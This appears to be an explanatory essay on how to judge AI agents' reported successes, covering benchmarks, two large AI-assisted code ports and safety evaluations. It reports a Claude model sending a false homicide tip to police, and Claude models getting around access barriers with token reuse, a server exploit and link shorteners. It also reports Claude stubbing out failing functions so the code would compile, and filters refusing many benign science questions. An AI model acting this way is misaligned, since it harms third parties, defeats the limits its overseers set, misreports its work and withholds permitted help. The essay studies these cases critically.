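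An automation rate of 41.3% measures what an agent can do once someone has decided well what the project requires. If the sales manager wanted an animation showing how her firm's cold stores work, a brief like those in the index would give the length, the style, the voice-over text and the drawings to use. She would have to decide all of that first, and might change her mind when she saw a draft.

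A success rate below half can still be useful. The judges took an average of 11.4 minutes to reach a verdict, compared with a median of 11.5 hours for the original work. If the manager could reject bad versions that quickly, it would be worth trying an agent first and hiring a freelancer if it failed. But the judges had a professional's finished version beside the agent's, which makes faults much easier to see. The manager would have only her brief, and might not notice a fault such as a wrong dimension in a drawing until someone built from it.

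The judges' reliability is also less certain than it looks. They agreed 94.4% of the time in 2025, when nearly everything failed. Two judges who each accepted 3% of the work at random would agree about as often:

$$0.97^2 + 0.03^2 \approx 0.94$$

To guard against this, Mazeika and colleagues rechecked every deliverable the judges had marked as a success. They expected the judges to agree less often as agents' work became more complex. A model that succeeds on two projects in five probably produces many more borderline cases, so its score depends more on the judges' standards than Manus's did.

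### A false tip to the police

None of these tests shows whether an agent will hold back when it shouldn't act. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes what Claude models did on real websites during tests and everyday work at the company.

In one test, the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 had to visit randomly chosen web pages, make up an example task for each and carry it out. One page was about an unsolved murder and had a police form for tips. The model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description in the area", though the page contained no description, and submitted the form. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the tip was dated 18 July and that police software or staff marked it as spam, so no detective followed it up. The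 police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the false tip "unacceptable".

The model used the computer successfully. It found the form, wrote a plausible entry that fit the form's purpose, and submitted it. It would have received full marks on a test that checked only whether the agent had completed a task on the page.

Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but it hadn't ruled out submitting forms. An office worker with the same instructions would have known not to invent evidence about a murder to test a web page. A list of forbidden actions can't cover every case like this, so an agent with access to the live web needs some of that understanding too. *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026) reports that Claude models also filed visa forms during tests.

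In other cases in Anthropic's account, the model got around an obstacle. Claude used a basic flaw in some software to run commands on a server, and it reached data that a website had put behind a fee or an access token. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Claude reused access tokens. The model also used link-shortening services to get past the limits of its own fetch tool. Unlike the police form case, these cases involved a barrier, which was a sign that somebody didn't want the model to continue. Persistence is useful when a search fails or a program crashes, but an agent has to distinguish those obstacles from restrictions.

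*OSWorld 2.0* had reported similar behaviour in its copies of websites. In about a third of 216 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, the agent bypassed the program's user interface, and in about 14% it extracted information that the program kept hidden. Much of this may be harmless, since using a script is often just quicker. But one agent published a project with a secret access key still in it, and another filled a disk by downloading 372 MB of audio when only about 398 MB was free.

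Anthropic says its cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September. Some of the cases involved US government websites, and the company briefed the White House and notified the agencies. It switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Its account doesn't include the number of runs without an incident, so readers can't use it to estimate how often a customer should expect one.

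### Measuring when an agent should hold back

OpenAI reports that in its internal test of computer-use safety, GPT-5.6 Sol had unsafe outcomes in 22.0% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in 2.4%. The rate was 9.5% for Claude Fable 5.1, 11.5% for Claude Opus 5 and 18.3% for Claude Fable 5.

These rates don't apply to ordinary office work, because OpenAI chose tasks likely to provoke misbehaviour and ran the models without some of its products' usual protections, such as asking the user to confirm an action. If it picked tasks where its earlier models had gone wrong, that would also exaggerate the improvement. The comparison with Anthropic's models is weaker still, because the companies' safeguards and computer tools differ and OpenAI designed the test. Even so, a fall from 22.0% to 2.4% on the same tasks is large, and it suggests that training can improve an agent's judgement as well as its skill.

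The remaining risk is not negligible. If the manager gave GPT-6 Astra 50 tasks as risky as these, under the same conditions, the chance of at least one unsafe outcome would be about 70%. Most of her real tasks would be much safer, but she might give an agent far more than 50.

OpenAI also repeated the test with Auto-review, a safeguard that checks an agent's actions and can refuse them. The rate fell from 22.0% to 4.3% for the older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 2.4% to 1.8% for GPT-6 Astra. Adding Auto-review to the older model's harness therefore produced most of the reduction that the newer model achieved through better judgement.

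## How to check a reported success

Suppose the sales manager reads that an agent rebuilt a competitor's customer database in a weekend. She can ask seven questions to judge whether the same product would work for her firm. The order matters because a bad answer to an early question makes the later ones less important.

1. *How did the company choose this example, and how many attempts were there?* Look for the number of tries and the rule for picking among them. An agent that succeeds only 10% of the time has an 88% chance of at least one success in 20 tries ($1 - 0.9^{20}$), and a video needs only one. Benchmark tables involve choices too. OpenAI's tables for GPT-6 Astra, for instance, give the best score at any effort setting. If a company doesn't mention failed attempts, its example shows that the agent can do the task but not how often.

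2. *What did people supply before and during the run?* Look for the instructions and files the agent started with, and for every message anyone sent it afterwards. A complete log is best. Without one, assume that someone planned the work and stepped in when it went wrong.

3. *How did anyone decide that it had succeeded?* Look for a test that existed before the run and that the agent couldn't change, and find out whether the score is strict or partial. A company that gives only lines of code or hours of work has reported how much the agent produced, which may have little to do with whether it was any good.

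4. *Does it repeat?* Look for several runs of the same task and for results on other tasks. Even ten successes in ten runs leave some doubt, since an agent that fails a quarter of the time would manage that about 6% of the time. A single run says almost nothing about the failure rate.

5. *What did it cost?* Count the failed attempts and the time people spent preparing, checking and repairing. If an attempt costs $5, checking it takes $10 of the manager's time and 40% of attempts succeed, each usable result costs $15/0.4, or $37.50. If the company gives only the price of the model, treat that as a minimum.

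6. *Who measured it?* Look for someone who has seen the files and doesn't sell the product. If nobody is named, assume the seller did the measuring. A seller's figure can still be right, and it deserves more trust if outsiders can rerun the test.

7. *How far does it carry over to other work?* List whatever made the task easy to specify, check or undo, and see how much of it the new work has in common. If the account is too vague for this, the result supports a claim about that one task only.

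### Two large rewrites

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version in a year, in the programming language Zig. In May 2026 he used Claude to move it to Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory mistakes behind Bun's crashes. Sumner reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) that moving the 535,496 lines took 11 days. He thinks three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year.

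In a larger and slower project, GitHub moved the software that runs its Copilot agents from TypeScript to more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about 14.5 weeks, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026). Stephen Toub, an engineer at GitHub's owner, Microsoft, led the work. His *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026) describes a rewrite of this size as unaffordable before agents.

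| | Bun | GitHub's Copilot software |
|---|---|---|
| Why this example? | Sumner's own program, chosen as an experiment | GitHub's own product, which it then publicised |
| What did people supply? | A porting guide, the order of the stages and close monitoring | The division into parts, reviews and connections to other software |
| How was success scored? | The old version's tests | The old version's end-to-end tests |
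| Does it repeat? | One port | One port, in 128 separately merged parts |
| What did it cost? | About $165,000 in model use, plus most of Sumner's time for 11 days | About $120,000 in model use, plus about three weeks of Toub's time and his colleagues' work |
| Who measured it? | Sumner, whose employer makes the model | Toub and GitHub, which sells Copilot |
| What does it carry over to? | Ports of programs with good tests | Ports that a team can make one part at a time |

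Neither example was chosen at random. Sumner expected his experiment to fail and planned to give it a week. A developer whose port failed in that week might not have written about it, so published ports can't show how often ports fail. Longer lists have the same problem, including *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026), which also names recent rewrites at Shopify, X and Discord. The companies chose to announce all three.

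### What one engineer did

GitHub promoted its rewrite as the work of "just one engineer and a team of agents". Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, calls this true in a narrow sense. Toub drove the port, but his teammates reviewed the work and built the connections that let other programs use the new code. Downie (2026), in *Making the migration affordable*, adds that engineers also contributed to the builds. Toub split the job among agents, and for one part he ran 15 sessions on separate copies of the code.

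Sumner comes closer to having worked alone, and his account shows how much work that took. He first decided to port the whole program at once and to make the Rust version resemble the Zig line by line, which shaped the rest of the work. He then spent about three hours discussing with Claude how each Zig pattern should look in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. He tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448.

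The main work ran as about 50 workflows, with up to 64 copies of Claude active at a time. In each workflow, one copy wrote code, at least two others looked for reasons it was wrong, and another applied the corrections. Claude wrote these workflows, but Sumner chose the stages and their order, so in this report's terms the port was a fixed workflow with agents inside it.

Sumner spent most of the 11 days reading the output and changing the instructions when something went wrong. About two minutes into the full run, copies of Claude began to undo one another's changes. Later, when he asked for code that would compile, Claude replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins. The tests would have caught the stand-ins eventually, but Sumner noticed them first. He told the reviewing copies to reject any workaround that needed a long comment to justify it, and the problem disappeared within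 hours.

A manager with no programming experience couldn't have done this. Sumner knew Zig and had already ported part of another program by hand for the first version of Bun. The developer of a smaller port, about 25,000 lines in two weeks, called it "human-directed, not autonomous code generation" (quoted in Willison, 2026). He had steered the agents with hundreds of small prompts.

### Tests that passed and bugs that remained

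Bun's tests are in TypeScript, so they could run on the Rust version without translation. On one Linux system, the tests made almost 1.4 million separate checks. Sumner waited until every test passed on all six platforms, confirmed that the tests were really running, and then merged the code.

An agent can also pass a test by weakening it, so it matters how the tests changed. In an online discussion, under the name Jarred, Sumner wrote that the merge changed 28 test files but deleted none, and that no existing test lost a check. One changed test had expected Bun to reject data nested 25,000 levels deep. The Rust version could handle that depth, so the test now uses 200,000 levels. The merge also added five tests, set not to run, for unfixed bugs in the port.

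The port introduced at least 19 further bugs, all since fixed. In one case, a line of Zig both checked a condition and added a file to a list. Rust removes checks of that kind from finished programs, so those programs no longer added the file. The versions developers use for testing kept the line and worked normally. In another case, Claude left a temporary value in place, which cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, a limit that real projects reached.

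Nineteen bugs is a small number for a program of this size, and the Rust version also fixed 128 bugs that the last Zig version had. But someone who judged the port only by its tests would have missed all 19.

Jovanović points out that no human read all 800,000 lines at GitHub, so the company relied on tests too. It moved one part at a time into the live product and ran the old end-to-end tests throughout. According to Engineer's Codex, it shipped 135 releases during the work. A mistake in one part would reach users while the rest of the old code was still in place, which makes the cause much easier to find. GitHub also measured the new software as three to six times faster in its standard setup, but much of that gain may come from the change of language and design, so it is a poor measure of the agents' skill.

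### Costs after the eleven days

Sumner merged the port on 14 May, but the first stable release came 14 weeks later, on 20 August. In that time, the team ran 11 rounds of security review and set up continuous tests that feed the program unusual input. In his complaint *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, Piirainen, who had switched all his work to Bun, lists a series of missed release dates, starting with 7 July. He also counted more than 5,000 proposed changes waiting for a decision.

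The 14 weeks should not all be attributed to the port. *Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026) reports that the release also fixed more than 2,900 issues and added many features. Even so, the port took 11 days to pass the tests, and 14 weeks is the better starting point for a buyer who wants to know when customers could rely on the result.

The savings are also harder to state than the costs. Sumner says that Bun would never have paid three salaries for a year to do the port, so the difference between those salaries and the $165,000 it cost isn't money saved. The realistic alternative was to keep fixing crashes one by one. Toub, quoted by Downie, sees a similar main benefit: "agents made an entire category of project feasible."

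Both accounts come from people with an interest in the outcome. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, and Sumner, who discloses this, used a version of Claude Fable 5 that wasn't yet on sale. The best reason to believe him is that other people use the result. Prisma, a database company, launched a service on the Rust version after testing it against failures the company had encountered with the old one. It also helps to check the first account of a project. *The Pulse*, a Pragmatic Engineer newsletter that retells the port step by step, gives about 1,600 compiler errors at a point where Sumner reports about 16,000.

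### What existing code and tests supply

In both projects, the old program defined most of what the new one should do. If a copy of Claude wasn't sure how Bun handled a damaged file, it could read the Zig code. Engineer's Codex says the existing application "acts as a specification" for this reason. In the smaller port that Willison quotes, the old and new versions had to produce identical output, byte for byte, so any difference was a mistake.

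The compiler and the tests also divided the job into separate tasks. Each of Sumner's 16,000 errors belonged to a particular file and disappeared from the list once fixed, so 64 copies of Claude could work through them at the same time. The project had an obvious stopping point, when the last test passed.

There is no such test for the manager's question about why manufacturers in her region are putting off new cold stores, so nothing would flag the error if the agent blamed high electricity prices when the real reason was a shortage of builders. She also can't hand the work to 64 copies of the agent until someone has decided which explanations are worth investigating. Engineer's Codex makes a similar point about new software, where the developers may not know what a screen should look like or whether a feature is needed. It also warns that even when rewriting an existing program, agents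 tend to miss undocumented behavior.

An agent can write tests for its own work, but if it has misunderstood the job, it may make the same mistake in the tests. A manager could check the work better by using answers she already has. Suppose she knows from sales visits why three companies delayed their cold stores. She can include those three in the companies she asks the agent about, without telling it the reasons, and see whether it finds them. Three companies are too few to estimate an error rate, but if the agent gets all three wrong, she has good reason not to rely on its report.

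### Eight successes in a row

An average success rate isn't enough to predict how often an agent will succeed repeatedly. Suppose two agents both succeed 80% of the time. The first has an 80% chance on every task. If it does any one task eight times, the chance that all eight attempts succeed is

$$0.8^8 \approx 0.17$$

The second agent always succeeds on half the tasks and succeeds 60% of the time on the other half. For a task picked at random, its chance of eight successes is

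$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 1^8 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.6^8 \approx 0.51$$

A firm that needs the same job done every week should prefer the second agent, as long as it can find out which half its job belongs to. For a firm with eight different jobs picked at random, the two agents are equally good, because each has an 80% chance of completing any one job and about a 17% chance of completing all eight.

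A tester has to repeat every task several times to tell these agents apart. With two runs per task, the first agent would succeed on both runs in 64% of tasks and the second in 68%, a difference that a test of ordinary size could easily miss. With eight runs, the first would succeed every time in 17% of tasks and the second in 51%.

Real agents look more like the second one. On the questions about spreadsheets and documents that Artificial Analysis asked five times each in 2026, Claude Opus 5 was right every time on 54% of them. If every question had been equally hard for it, an average of 66%, the highest of any model, would have produced five correct answers on only about 13% of questions ($0.66^5$). Since Claude Opus 5 averaged no more than 66% overall, it must have averaged at most

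$$\frac{66 - 54}{100 - 54} \approx 26\%$$

on the questions it didn't always get right. GRID's spreadsheet agent was similar, since most tasks came out the same way in every run. So a user who tries an agent several times on her own recurring task can learn much more than she would from its average score. A second attempt is less useful if the task is one that the agent nearly always fails.

### What a time horizon measures

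METR, the group that tested agents on twelve tasks in 2023, is best known for measuring an agent's *time horizon*, the length of task that the agent completes 50% of the time. Length means how long the task takes a skilled person. An agent with a ten-hour horizon might finish a ten-hour task in one hour, but it fails half of such tasks.

To find the horizon, METR gives an agent tasks of many lengths and fits a curve to the results. One way to write the curve is

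$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the time a person needs, $h$ is the horizon, $p(t)$ is the agent's chance of success, and $\beta$ sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, the chance is one half. If $\beta$ is 1 and the horizon is ten hours, the agent succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take a person two and a half hours, and 98% of the time on tasks of about 12 minutes. An office that can't easily catch mistakes should care more about the shorter times. In METR's first results, horizons at 80% were about a fifth as long as those at 50%.

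METR introduced the measure in March 2025, when the best model had a horizon of about 50 minutes and the figure had been doubling roughly every seven months. By February 2026, its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was more than ten hours, with a very wide margin of error because few of METR's tasks were that long. The problem gets worse with stronger models, since any horizon beyond the longest tasks is an extrapolation.

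METR also says its tasks are tidier than ordinary work. Most involve software and have results that a program can score, and the agent rarely has to deal with other people or a situation that changes while it works. The people METR timed had the right skills but didn't know the particular project. When METR compared outside contractors with the regular maintainers of its own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to make the same fixes. Work that takes a newcomer ten hours could therefore take an employee who knows the project between half an hour and two hours.

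### How much people do in ordinary use

Most organisations don't let their agents run for long. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, a December 2025 study based on a survey of 306 practitioners and 20 case studies, 68% of the agents took at most ten steps before a person had to step in, and 74% relied mainly on people to judge the results. These figures reflect caution and cost as well as ability, since a developer may stop an agent after ten steps even if it could manage a hundred.

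Anthropic's 2026 study of agent autonomy in Claude Code suggests that people supervise agents differently as they gain experience. New users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving every action to watching the agent and stepping in.

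Records of everyday work are more informative than a single famous project because they include the failures. Microsoft used GitHub's coding agent for ten months on the core of .NET, a set of programming tools. The agent proposed 878 changes, and the team accepted 535. daily.dev's summary gives a success rate of 67.9%. Since 535 is 60.9% of 878, that rate must leave out about 90 proposals, probably ones still waiting for a decision.

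The agent did best at removing and tidying code (84.7% success) and worst at making code faster (54.5%). It handled well-defined, mechanical jobs well but had trouble with decisions about the program's overall design. Reviewing the changes replaced writing them as the slowest part of the work. Acceptance doesn't show that the agent made a change unaided, since reviewers may have asked for corrections first.

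### When a score is too low

The seven questions also apply to reported failures. A bad result can come from the way someone ran the test, and a forecaster who takes such a result at face value will underestimate the agent.

Poor preparation often lowers an agent's success rate. In the .NET project, the rate was 41.7% before the team gave the agent proper instructions for setting up its working environment, and about 71% afterwards. The model may also have improved over the ten months, but a manager who judged the agent by the earlier rate would have badly underestimated it. A weak harness can also lower the success rate, as it did for some models that built workbooks.

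Tight test limits can make a model look worse than it is and exaggerate its successor's improvement. OpenAI tested whether agents could turn 20 recent flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5% and GPT-6 Astra scored 39.0%, about seven times as much. According to a footnote, the low score was due to the test's 300-turn limit, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 11.5% when it ran into fewer limits. GPT-6 Astra's score was about 3.4 times that figure.

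Refusals are harder to score. Anthropic's filters for Claude Fable 5 blocked many questions about biology, chemistry, cybersecurity and AI engineering. A tester could count each refusal as a failure or pass the question to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* (2026) reports that Vals AI tried both methods on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. Claude Fable 5 scored 93.18% and ranked second with the older model's help, but scored 55.56% and ranked 94th when refusals counted as failures.

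If both figures come from the same answers, the difference of 37.6 points consists of questions that Claude Fable 5 refused and Claude Opus 4.8 got right. Claude Fable 5 therefore answered at most 62.4% of the questions itself, and was right on at least

$$\frac{55.56}{62.38} \approx 89\%$$

of those. The lower score is the right one for a biologist who wants to know what she would get without a substitute model. It is far too low for anyone asking how much science the model knows. On Vals AI's overall index, where few questions set off the filters, counting refusals as failures cost only 0.22 points.

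Some testers leave out models that refuse most of the questions. For this reason, OpenAI's tables have no scores for Claude Fable 5 or 5.1 on three biology and chemistry tests. A reader who sees a blank there, or sees GPT-6 Astra in first place, shouldn't conclude that the Claude models would have done worse.

Errors in a test's answer key limit the highest score an agent can get. Suppose 5% of the reference answers are wrong and a good agent never matches them. A perfect agent would score 95%, and one that scored 91.5% would have failed on only $3.5/95$, or 3.7%, of the valid questions. Its failure rate based on the published score would be 8.5%, more than twice as high. Impossible tasks have the same effect, and OpenAI notes that some of the 20 browser flaws may not allow a full attack.

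A correct result can also be out of date. On Terminal-Bench Science, a test of scientific work at a computer's command line, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 22.4% and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, scored 64.6%. Citing the first figure as the limit of what agents can do would have been wrong as soon as Astra came out. Before relying on a reported failure, the manager should check which model failed and whether anyone has rerun the test.

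### How much of the gap is left

OpenAI argues that agents can now take over most of what people used to do for models. It describes GPT-6 Astra as handling "the most demanding professional work with unmatched speed, accuracy, and judgment". Its best evidence is ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules an agent must work out by playing. Nobody plans the steps or supplies the facts, so the usual objection to exam scores doesn't apply. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%, up from 17.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI changed two harness settings for the new model, which could explain part of the 82-point rise but is unlikely to explain all of it.

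Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, said that GPT-6 Astra beat the foundation's human baseline for efficient use of actions on 96% of levels. He called this "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". On this view, an agent that can learn a strange environment as efficiently as a person should be able to learn to work in an office, and the remaining failures are mostly due to limited tools, access and time.

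Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues think that a wide gap remains, at least in research. Their agents handled the engineering but gave up on ideas too soon, and the original authors rejected both papers. They argue that faster engineering can't make up for this, because the bottleneck in a project is now deciding what to pursue and what a result means.

ARC-AGI-3 isn't evidence against that argument, because a game responds to every move and the agent can tell when it has finished a level, whereas a research question gives no such signal. Sumner's port is closer to the game, since Claude could see from every failing test that it wasn't done.

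But the two rejected papers and the repeat run came from Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 17.8% on ARC-AGI-3. If learning an unfamiliar game and judging an unfamiliar research problem draw on the same ability, GPT-6 Astra should do much better on the same unpublished questions. If it also stopped after only a few small tests, that would strongly support Kirgis and colleagues.
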